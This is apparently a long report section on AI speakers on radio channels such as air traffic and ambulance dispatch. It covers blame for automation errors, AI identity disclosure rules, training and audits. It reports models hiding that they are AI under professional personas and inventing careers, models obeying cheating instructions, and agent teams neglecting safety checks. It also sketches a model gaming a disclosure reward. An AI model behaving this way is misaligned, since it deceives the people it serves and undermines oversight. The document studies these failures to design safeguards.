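*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for automated systems they barely control. The supervisor of forty AI speakers could easily end up in that position. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

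One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft.

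Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but objects to accounts that consider only those mistakes. A few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens. Elish also studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. But the law can also hold the human operator responsible. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

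People sometimes blame the machine rather than the nearest human. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could only have learned of the malfunction from patients who felt pain. This is a reason to be careful with announcements, because a controller who has heard "AI pilot" can no longer say they had no way of knowing.

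### A wrong readback

Suppose a controller tells an AI pilot to hold short of runway two zero right. The AI reads back "hold short runway two zero left", the busy controller doesn't catch the error, and the aircraft rolls onto two zero right. Another aircraft has to abandon its landing. The table shows how the argument might go afterwards.

| | No announcement | "AI pilot" | "AI pilot, Northern Freight" |
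|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | The AI made an error and the controller missed it | The same, unless the announcement makes the controller listen harder | The same as for "AI pilot" |
| **Case against the controller** | "You didn't check the readback" | "You didn't check it, and you knew it was an AI" | The same as for "AI pilot" |
| **Case against the operator** | "You put an AI on the frequency without telling anyone" | "Your AI got it wrong", once people find out whose it is | "Your AI got it wrong", from the start |

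If an AI agent doesn't announce itself, the controller can say that they would have listened more carefully had they known it was an AI. This may not help much with the FAA, whose rule on checking readbacks specifically mentions hold-short instructions. An announcement lets the agent's operator say that it gave fair warning. Adding the operator's name makes it easier to complain to the right company, but the operator can still use that defense.

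If a safety pilot is on board, as on Merlin's Rhode Island flight, that person is also easy to blame because they are present. The controller and the safety pilot could then take most of the blame, although neither wrote or tested the software.

### Whom people blame when a human and a machine both fail

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes a case that closely resembles the wrong readback. Participants read about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver made a mistake, the backup failed to correct it, and a pedestrian died. In one study, a human backup got a blame rating of about 70 and a machine backup about 49. The machine's rating combined blame for the car and its maker, so the lower rating applied to the company too. When only one driver made a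 mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine.

People may even blame themselves more when they work with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member team that had mishandled bank loans, without being told which member was at fault, and divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. When the second member was an AI instead of a person, they assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, partly because they thought the AI had less freedom to decide for itself. This happened whether they imagined being the human or judged somebody else.

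Being unable to prevent an accident doesn't seem to excuse people much either. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, told 250 people about a car that drove itself for a long time and then suddenly prompted its driver to take over. The driver failed and the car crashed. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver about 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but didn't blame the driver any less, even when the driver's mind had just wandered. People might similarly blame a controller who misses an AI's first error after an hour of perfect readbacks.

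By contrast, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, regardless of which would find the situation harder. But the study compared a machine driver with a human driver, rather than having people divide blame between two partners. Its finding may apply better to an AI pilot whose mistake no controller had a chance to catch.

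In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a human or an AI told the other to make money, and the other chose to do it by hacking banks. People put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. By analogy, they might blame the AI that entered the runway more than the controller who let it enter.

These experiments don't show how an announcement affects blame, because an announcement changes what the controller knows at the time, and none of them varied that. Participants always knew that a machine was involved, as the public would after an investigation, whether or not the AI had announced itself on the radio. The results therefore suggest that people may blame controllers too much for an AI's errors even if the AI doesn't announce itself.

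The closest research is on radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. But an AI that flags a scan warns the radiologist about that particular patient, while the label "AI pilot" is a much weaker warning because it applies equally to every call the aircraft makes.

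Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable when they saw the AI's error rates. Publishing error rates for AI pilots might protect controllers in the same way and help them decide which calls to check.

### When the law removes the AI from the list

An AI is not a legal person, so people who blame "the AI" have to put that blame somewhere else if the case reaches court. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that blame goes. In the study, 199 people acted as jurors in cases such as one in which an AI agent deleted a business's data. They first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. They then divided it again after being told that the AI could not bear fault.

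Of the participants who passed an attention check, 36% put some fault on the AI in at least one case. When they had to move that fault, they gave some of it to the victim or the user, instead of all of it to the company, in 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI. Part of this shift was arithmetic, since the remaining shares had to grow to add up to 100%. In 27% of the judgements, the victim's or user's share grew more than proportionally.

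Three participants started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, but ended up in different places:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three, at first** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| **One gave the AI's share to the company** | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| **One increased everyone's share in proportion** | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| **One moved blame to the victim and user** | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

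If the loss were $100,000 and each party paid only its own share, the company would owe $55,000 under the first revised division and $30,000 under the last.

The company was on the list throughout, but people still shifted blame elsewhere. Naming the operator on a radio channel would therefore let people assign the AI's share of the blame to the operator, but wouldn't guarantee that they do.

A legal rule could assign responsibility more reliably than a label. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an employer takes on all of an employee's share of liability, and that courts could treat an AI's share the same way. Another option is strict product liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The EU will apply this to AI products released from 9 December 2026, but no US state has adopted such a rule for AI. Either approach would work without the AI identifying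 itself, as long as investigators could find out which company ran it.

### What controllers want

*A Further Study into Interactions Between Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems and ATC* (2024), from the controllers' federation IFATCA, quotes the federation's policy that controllers should not be liable for accidents resulting from unmanned operations that break international, national or local rules. The policy is not law, and it does not cover a wrong readback if the AI aircraft was following all the rules.

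However, the policy would make a disclosure rule more valuable to controllers. If regulators required unmanned aircraft to announce an AI pilot, an operator that stayed silent would be breaking the rules. Under IFATCA's policy, controllers would not be liable for an accident caused by that silence.

Aviation also has a more precise way to move responsibility. When a collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend, the pilot must normally follow it, even if it contradicts the controller. Once the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow that instruction, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller takes that responsibility back after acknowledging a report that the aircraft has resumed its clearance. IFATCA wants the same arrangement when a remotely piloted aircraft swerves automatically.

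Everyone can tell when this transfer happens, and it covers only the risk that the controller cannot manage. The label "AI pilot" doesn't show when a transfer happens or what it covers. A phrase such as "unable to follow amended clearance" would come closer, because the controller would know which part of the job the AI had stopped doing.

### What operators ask an AI to do

Responsibility also affects what people do before anything goes wrong. The bargaining experiments suggest that people can end up worse off when they hand a decision to an AI. But *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that delegating can also make people more comfortable with cheating.

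Participants watched ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple machine do it. The first study had 597 participants, and a second with 801 had very similar results.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
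| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers counted people as honest on the dial only if they chose full accuracy, so the last figure may look worse than it would under a looser definition. But the main findings held when they used the reported numbers instead. People cheated more when they could get a dishonest result without having to ask for it explicitly.

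In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language and gave them to human agents and language models. The humans obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. The models obeyed about 60% of such instructions in a tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may refuse more often.

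An ambulance service could create the same temptation by telling an AI dispatcher to "keep reported response times under eight minutes". The AI might delay recording the start of a call, even though no manager had asked it to lie. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat less when they would look dishonest to themselves or others. If so, operators might set an AI's goals more carefully when the AI gives their name, but the experiments didn't test this. A record of the operator's instructions would probably matter more, since the name alone doesn't show what the operator asked for.

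### When everyone is responsible

AI agents can also leave a problem for someone else to deal with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others. In one task, the agents had to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both.

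Teams tended to sacrifice safety more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was five points or less.

The main reason was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it was missing patients and to try to fix it. Across all five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. This figure is less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

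Telling every agent it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. Making one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any agent's work, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. In a second task, recommending news articles, the safety lead alone made no clear difference, but the lead and the specification together recovered about two thirds of the gap.

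All the team members were Claude models, so the experiment can't show how people would behave alongside them. But the problem could plausibly arise on a channel shared by people and AI agents. If a paramedic reports a blocked road while AI dispatchers for ambulance, fire and police are all listening, each might leave it to another to warn the crews, and the humans might assume that one of the AIs had done it. The channel's rules could prevent this by making one station responsible for passing on road closures.

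This is different from naming an operator. Naming "Northern Freight" lets people know whom to contact about an error, but doesn't assign anyone to look for errors. The safety lead also had the power to fix what it found. If an operator put a human "in charge of safety" without any way to stop the AI, that person would be in the position Elish warns about.

### Testing whether a name helps

An experiment with mock jurors could separate the effects of the announcement from those of the AI itself. All jurors would read about the same runway incident and learn that the pilot was an AI. The researchers would vary only what the controller had heard beforehand: no label, "AI pilot", or "AI pilot, Northern Freight". Jurors could divide blame among the controller, the safety pilot, the operator and the software's developer.

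The researchers would also need to vary who was at fault. In half of the stories, the operator would have skipped a test on parallel runways. In the other half, the AI would have correctly read back an instruction that the controller had got wrong. Naming the operator improves accountability if it moves blame towards the operator in the first case but not in the second. If it does so in both, it has only given people someone easier to blame. If answers varied as much as they did in Nyilasy and colleagues' second study, detecting a five-point shift would take about 330 jurors per group.

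Researchers could test whether naming operators makes them more careful by repeating the die-roll experiment with one change, telling some participants that the machine would give their name with every report. If those participants set the dial to full accuracy more often than the others, that would be evidence that naming has this effect.

Evidence from real channels would matter most. After each AI error, regulators could record how long a report took to reach someone who could change the software, and whether other aircraft running the same version later made the same mistake. They could then compare channels where the AI says its operator's name with channels where the name is only in a log. If operators fix faults equally quickly on both, there is little reason to use airtime for the name.

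## Training AI agents to identify themselves

An identification rule works only if AI agents follow it in unscripted exchanges. An operator can use ordinary software to add a fixed announcement to the AI's messages or instruct the model in its prompt to identify itself, and the developer can train the model to do so. Each method can fail where another works, so a safety-critical channel will probably need all three.

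### Software, prompt or training

In the ambulance example, the AI dispatcher's language model would write each message as text, and a speech program would read it out over the radio. A few lines of ordinary code between the two could add "This is an AI dispatcher" to the first message of every shift. Nobody could remove this sentence by manipulating the model, because the code adds it after the model has written the message.

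Code can add a fixed announcement that the agent is an AI, but it can't answer questions. If a paramedic asks an hour later, "Am I talking to a real person?", the model has to reply, and "Yes, go ahead" would contradict the announcement. Code could block obvious denials such as "I'm human", but it would probably miss implied ones such as "I've been dispatching for twenty years". The announcement also becomes false if a human dispatcher takes over and nobody turns it off.

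A prompt is the written instructions that the operator gives the model before it starts work. It can tell the agent to identify itself when someone asks, when someone joins late and at handovers, and the operator can change it in minutes. However, the operator can also leave that instruction out, or tell the agent to deny being AI, as Yan and colleagues' prompts told their chat agents to do.

Training adjusts the model using many examples, so that it tends to identify itself even when the prompt doesn't mention doing so. This protects listeners from a careless operator, but trained behavior takes longer to change than a prompt, and an instruction can still override the training.

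| What goes wrong | Fixed announcement | Instruction in the prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out the opening announcement | Prevents the problem | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |
| A listener asks later whether the speaker is an AI | No help | Helps | Helps |
| The operator's prompt doesn't mention identity | Opening is still right | No help | Helps |
| The prompt gives the model a human persona | Opening is still right | Helps if it is specific | May give way |
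| A human takes over | Makes things worse until somebody turns it off | Helps if the model knows about the handover | Helps if the model knows about the handover |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Most operators build on a model that another company trained, so they start with that company's rules. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI publish theirs.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mainly on Claude's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out sensible rules for itself, but the document also lists some things Claude should never do. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes a firm rule that Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". This applies even when Claude is playing an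 AI character with another name.

An ambulance service could therefore call its Claude dispatcher "Ava", but Ava would have to tell a paramedic who sincerely asked that it was an AI. The rule mentions only AI personas, but a human persona would also break it if listeners didn't know they were hearing an AI. The word "sincerely" seems to allow Claude to play a human in a game when a user asks it to, since that user already knows it is an AI. On a radio channel, though, other listeners would hear the game without having agreed to it.

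It is less clear whether Claude may wait until somebody asks before saying it is an AI. A voice that only gives instructions is arguably not deceiving anyone, even if listeners assume it is human. Staying silent about being an AI is much harder to defend if the voice also says "um" and complains about the long shift.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI sets system rules. The "developer" is the company building a product on the model. On a radio channel, that would usually be the operator.

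The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) instructed models, by default, not to mislead users, developers or third parties. This rule covered false statements and deliberate silence about something that would materially change a user's understanding. An AI dispatcher might well break it by hiding that it is an AI from crews who would act differently if they knew.

But this ban was a user-level default, so an operator could override it with an explicit instruction, though not with a persona alone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells a bot called Fred not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". Fred hides which model it is, but not that it is a bot, so the example doesn't settle whether an operator could order a model to claim to be human. The root rules require models to avoid breaking the law,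 so a model may have to refuse such an order where the law requires a truthful answer.

Defaults that users can override create another problem on a shared channel. If the software treats everyone on the radio as a user, one paramedic could tell the AI dispatcher to stop announcing that it is an AI, and the other listeners would no longer hear the announcement. The operator can prevent this by requiring the announcement in its own instructions, which take priority over those of users.

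The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance arranged around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Another value, care, includes following relevant professional norms. On the radio, those norms include saying which station is speaking.

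Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles. If the ban on misleading people is still one of those principles, operators probably have about as much freedom as before. In August, OpenAI had also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which sounds closer to a capability label than to an announcement of identity.

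Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may not always comply. OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters.

### Sixteen models with a job title

Diep's *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* provides the best evidence on how a human persona affects whether a model identifies itself as an AI. Diep tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, from seven companies. They ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

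Diep tested each model with six prompts. One was empty, one described the model as an AI assistant, and the other four told it that it was a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician. The neurosurgeon prompt gave the model 25 years of experience at top medical centres. Diep ran 50 four-question conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which produced 19,200 answers.

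The questions covered how the model had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limitations were, and how it could justify relying on its own judgement. They didn't include "Are you an AI?", so a model could fail to mention being an AI without denying it. Another AI model judged whether the tested model acknowledged being an AI in each answer. An indirect acknowledgement, such as a description of how developers had trained it, was enough.

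With the two neutral prompts, the models acknowledged being AI in 99.8% to 99.9% of answers. With the professional prompts, they did so in 36.2%. The rate was highest for the financial advisor (60.1%), followed by the small business owner (34.3%), the musician (26.5%) and the neurosurgeon (24.0%). In one conversation, a model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

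The neurosurgeon persona was least likely to acknowledge being an AI in its first answer. It did so only 3.8% of the time, which implies a rate of about 31% across the other three answers. A paramedic on a busy channel may only have time to ask one question, and so would hear only the first answer.

A bigger model would not reliably solve the problem. Under the professional prompts, individual models acknowledged being AI between 2.8% and 74.2% of the time, and the correlation with size was weak and not statistically significant. Results for one persona also poorly predicted results for another. Some models acknowledged being AI 55 to 69 percentage points more often as a financial advisor than as a neurosurgeon, so an operator would need to test the exact prompt it plans to use.

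Diep then tried three changes to the neurosurgeon prompt, with another 12,800 answers.

| Change to the prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The last change raised the figure by more than 10 points in twelve of the sixteen models and lowered it by 8 points in one. The models were able to say they were AI while staying in role, but a general request for honesty did little to make them do so. Operators who expect the word "roleplaying" to keep a model honest may find that it makes the model less honest.

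Even with the best instruction, the model didn't mention being an AI in a third of its answers. This result may understate the instruction's effect, because the instruction applied only if somebody asked about the model's "true nature", and the questions asked about that only indirectly. The model would probably say so more often if asked directly, "Are you an AI?", but Diep didn't test that.

The study has other weaknesses. Diep used only one wording for each persona, and one of the sixteen models tested also judged the answers. Its judgments matched Diep's own labels on 94.9% of a selected sample of 177 answers, but nobody else checked those labels. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

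A prompt that begins "You are a veteran dispatcher with 25 years of experience" would be very similar to Diep's neurosurgeon prompt. The simplest precaution is to leave out the biography. An operator who wants short, calm messages in standard phrases can ask for them directly.

### Closed models and voice agents

Diep's results may not apply to closed models such as Claude or the GPT models in ChatGPT, which were trained differently. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's closed models, but for compliance with the entire Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

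These figures can't show how often the models hide being an AI. The test had 596 prompts for 225 separate parts of the Spec, an average of fewer than three per part, on topics from conflicting instructions to writing style. The prompts were also simple, everyday requests, whereas the risk in a dispatch room comes from long shifts, interruptions and personas.

Both studies used text, and voice agents can fail in additional ways. A voice agent might mishear "Are you a robot?" over a siren and answer a different question. Listeners may also be less likely to ask if the voice sounds human. In June 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's voice with subtler intonation and more realistic pauses, which make it pleasant in conversation but easier to mistake for a person's.

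An operator could test its own voice agent fairly easily by giving it the prompt it will use at work and playing it the same question over recorded radio noise, once at the start of a shift and again after several hours of traffic.

### A training set for an ambulance dispatcher

A developer could train the dispatcher in two stages. The model would first learn to imitate good example replies. It would then produce several replies to each new situation, and a scoring system would reward the better ones. Both stages need examples of situations where identification is difficult.

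| Situation | A good reply | The mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The shift begins | "All units, this is Metro AI Dispatch. I'm an AI system." | Giving only "Metro Dispatch" |
| A fire officer who joined late calls for the first time | "Engine 4, Metro AI Dispatch, I'm an AI system. Go ahead." | Assuming the officer heard the opening |
| A paramedic asks, "Are you a real person?" | "No, I'm an AI. Do you want a human dispatcher?" | Changing the subject |
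| A nurse asks it to pass on a message | "Metro AI Dispatch, relaying from City Hospital: bay four is ready." | Leaving crews unsure whose information it is |
| A power line falls in front of an ambulance | "Medic 6, stop, wires down ahead." | Announcing itself first |
| A human dispatcher takes over | "All units, a human dispatcher is taking over now." | Continuing to answer calls |

The emergency examples need the most care, because a model could learn to skip the announcement whenever a call sounds tense. The training set should include calls that sound urgent but aren't, such as one from an angry crew about a missed meal break. It should also include examples in which the dispatcher identifies itself in its next routine message to a crew that has heard only the warning.

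Many of the training examples should be ordinary follow-up messages, with no announcement, to a crew that already knows the model is an AI. If every example contains an announcement, the model may learn to identify itself in all 200 messages it sends an hour.

Some of the questions should be indirect, because indirect questions are where the personas in Diep's audit caused trouble. A paramedic might ask, "How long have you worked this area?" or "Can you see the smoke from there?" A good answer to the second would be "No, I'm an AI and I have no camera there." An answer that only sounded experienced could send the ambulance the wrong way.

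When the AI dispatcher relays a message, crews should know both who supplied the information and who passed it on, because either could have made a mistake. If the dispatcher doesn't name the hospital, crews may think the AI decided that bay four was ready. If it repeats the nurse's words without saying that it is relaying them, crews may think they have heard the nurse.

When a human takes over, the software needs to signal this to the model, which can't see someone sit down at the desk. If the human types messages for the same synthetic voice to read out, the voice will still sound like the AI, so the human should state in the first message that a person is now choosing the words. When the AI resumes, it should identify itself again.

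Each situation should appear under several prompts. One prompt could be neutral, one could use a name such as Erica, one could describe a veteran dispatcher, one could leave out identification, and one could order the model to say it is human. Six situations, five prompts and 40 wordings of each combination would give the developer 1,200 examples. The developer should reserve some other personas for testing, because good behaviour in one role is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

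Training can't help listeners the model can't detect, such as someone who tunes in late and never transmits. They would still need the "AI" in the call sign.

### Rewarding the listener's understanding

The scoring system in the second stage could undo much of this work. A phrase is the easiest thing to reward, because a program can count how often the dispatcher says "AI". Suppose an announcement on the twelve-person ambulance channel takes two seconds, and adding "AI" to a message takes half a second. The table compares three dispatchers over an hour with 200 messages. The score in the last column is one point for each listener who knows the dispatcher is an AI, minus a tenth of a point for each second of airtime.

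| What the dispatcher does | Airtime | Listeners who know | Score for saying "AI" | Score for listeners' understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces itself at the start | 2 seconds | 11 | 1 | 10.8 |
| Says "AI" in every message | 100 seconds | 12 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Announces itself at the start and when the fire officer first calls | 4 seconds | 12 | 2 | 11.6 |

Scoring dispatchers by how often they say the phrase favours the one that wastes the most airtime. Giving a single point for an opening announcement would avoid this but score the other two equally, even though one of them left the fire officer uninformed. The penalty for airtime is arbitrary, and a service with a quiet channel could set it lower.

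A dispatcher could also earn the reward with an announcement that nobody takes in, such as by rushing through it at the end of a long message. Or it could say, "I'm an AI, and in my twenty years on this job I've never seen that bridge flood." Diep's marking rule would count this as an acknowledgement, because it accepted answers even if the model stayed in character. That is reasonable for measuring whether models mention being AI at all, but a developer who used the same rule as a reward could train the model to say it is an AI while still inventing a career.

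The developer could measure understanding by pausing a simulated shift and asking listeners whether the last speaker was a person or an AI, whether that speaker could see the road, and whom they would contact if it made a mistake. Paying people to answer these questions for every training example would cost too much. A second AI model could replace most of the listeners, and people could check a sample of its answers. The model would have to be given the same noisy audio the crews hear, because with a clean transcript it would pick up announcements that a paramedic would miss.

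If listeners know the dispatcher is an AI but still expect it to see a flooded bridge, repeating the announcement won't help them. The developer should reword the announcement to say what the dispatcher cannot see, then ask listeners again what they expect it to see.

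## Checking that speakers are what they say they are

Even a well-trained AI speaker can break an identification rule once an operator gives it a new prompt or connects it to a busy radio channel. An audit can measure how often this happens, but it is much less useful against someone impersonating the tower, because an impostor won't submit a system for testing. Machine-readable marks can help with impostors, but only if nearly every honest station uses them.

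### What developers publish about their agents

Few developers' documents tell an auditor whether an agent discloses that it is an AI. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues surveyed 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found no documented default for disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of them. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent.

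Machine-readable marks were also uncommon. Three agents could watermark the media they generated. Seven had published a stable software name and a range of internet addresses, which websites could use to recognise them. Six instead made their traffic look like it came from a person using the Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent added a digital signature to its web requests.

Missing documents don't prove that an agent hides what it is. The researchers relied on public information and did not test the agents' behaviour. They asked the companies for corrections but got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. The survey predates the EU's duty to inform people, which began in August 2026, and it excludes specialised systems such as AI pilots. Somebody has to test an AI dispatcher to find out what it does.

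### Five failures to count

The table shows five ways identification could fail on the ambulance channel. Each needs its own failure rate because each can happen only in certain situations.

| Failure | Example | Divide the number of failures by |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | A crew finishes its first exchange with the AI dispatcher without hearing that it is an AI | First contacts |
| Late announcement | The crew hears it only after acting on a routine instruction | First contacts |
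| False denial | A paramedic asks, "Are you a real person?" and the AI answers, "Yes, go ahead" | Times somebody asks |
| Wrong operator named | The AI gives the name of the company that ran it last year | Times the AI names an operator |
| Human marked as AI | A human takes over, but the software keeps adding "AI" to the call sign | Messages from humans |

The last row stops an operator from getting a perfect score by marking every message as AI. It also matters to crews, because they may talk differently to a machine.

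An auditor shouldn't add the five rates together. A hundred slightly late announcements may do less harm than one false denial to a paramedic who asked because an instruction sounded wrong.

### Four stages of an audit

The auditor should begin with the exact prompt and software that the operator will use, because Diep's results for one persona poorly predicted those for another. A second AI can play the crews, so the auditor can run thousands of conversations. These conversations should include handovers, late joiners and indirect questions. The auditor should also keep some test questions secret, or the operator could train the model to pass them.

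The next step is simulator trials with people, who interrupt, mishear and talk over one another in ways that a scripted test may miss. For example, if the AI announces itself just as a paramedic presses the transmit button, the AI's text log will contain the full announcement even though nobody heard it. The auditor should therefore score what came out of the crews' radios, and ask the crews afterwards who they thought was speaking.

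Once the system is in service, the auditor can record live traffic. Recordings alone may not reveal an unannounced AI that sounds like a person, so the auditor also needs the operator's log of which messages the AI composed and when a human took over. Reviewing every call, as Anoka County plans to do, would be hard on a busier channel. Listening to 10,000 contacts of 30 seconds each would take 83 hours. Software could screen all of them for missing announcements while people check a random sample, plus every handover and every call in which somebody asked whether the speaker was human. If the AI fails clearly more often in live traffic than it did in testing, the tests were too easy.

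The last stage is a review after each incident. The operator should save the audio, the prompt, the software version and the staff rota before changing anything. Investigators can then work out whether the AI left out the announcement, another transmission blocked it, or the listener heard it and forgot. The AI may need retraining if it left out the announcement, or a rule to repeat the announcement if it was blocked. Incidents can't show how often the AI fails, because people investigate only the contacts that went wrong, but each incident can be turned into a new test for the first stage.

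### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an AI fails to announce itself in a proportion *p* of first contacts. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor can set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. When that rate is small, it is about 3/*n*.

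| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A channel with 10,000 contacts a day could have ten failures a day even if its AI had passed 3,000 trials without a mistake. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%.

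The calculation works only if the trials are independent. Several answers from one conversation are not independent, because a language model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one. A model will probably repeat an earlier statement that it is an AI, and may well keep claiming a medical career it has invented.

Suppose an auditor collects 300 clean answers by asking four questions in each of 75 conversations. If the model always gets all four right or all four wrong, the auditor has only 75 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4% instead of 1%. If answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers are equivalent to roughly 120 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.5%. The simplest solution is to treat each conversation as one trial that fails if any answer in it fails.

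Live contacts can be related too. If somebody deletes a line from the prompt at 6 a.m., the agent may omit the announcement from every contact that day. Ten thousand contacts with the announcement on Monday are weak evidence about Tuesday if the operator changed the prompt overnight. The auditor should rerun the tests after each change to the prompt or model.

Rare situations need their own trials. If one first contact in 200 comes from a late joiner, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about 15 such contacts. Even if all 15 go well, the upper bound on the failure rate for late joiners is about 18%. The auditor could stage 300 late arrivals in testing much sooner than they would turn up in live traffic.

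### Phantom controllers

Anyone with a suitable radio can transmit on an air traffic frequency, and somebody who does so to give pilots false instructions is called a phantom controller. In April 2025 somebody broadcast an unauthorised "go around" at Cincinnati/Northern Kentucky International Airport, according to AirlineGeeks' *‘Malicious’ Radio Transmissions Heard During Aircraft Emergency* (2025). About 15 minutes later, the controller warned an American Airlines crew about it as they diverted there with an engine problem.

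Other cases have involved repeated calls. *Weaponized ATC Calls Threaten African Air Safety* (Huber, 2024) describes at least ten reports of fake controllers on frequencies run from Mogadishu. The fake controllers contradicted the real controller's instructions, in some cases by falsely telling aircraft to climb. Australian police investigated 15 incidents at Melbourne Airport and a second airport, according to AirlineRatings' *Australian police seek hoax air traffic controller*.

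A rule requiring AI speakers to identify themselves would not have stopped any of these people. If most AI speakers followed it, listeners would more easily mistake an impostor's synthetic voice for a human controller's.

The FAA already has a procedure for false or deceptive transmissions. Controllers must:

1. correct the false information
2. broadcast an alert on every frequency in the affected area
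3. collect information about the incident
4. report it to the operations supervisor.

The sample alert in *False or Deceptive Communications* tells pilots to "exercise extreme caution on all frequencies and verify instructions". The FAA's *Use of Communications* then requires the facility's manager to arrange a conference call with officials responsible for security and radio spectrum, and to save the recordings.

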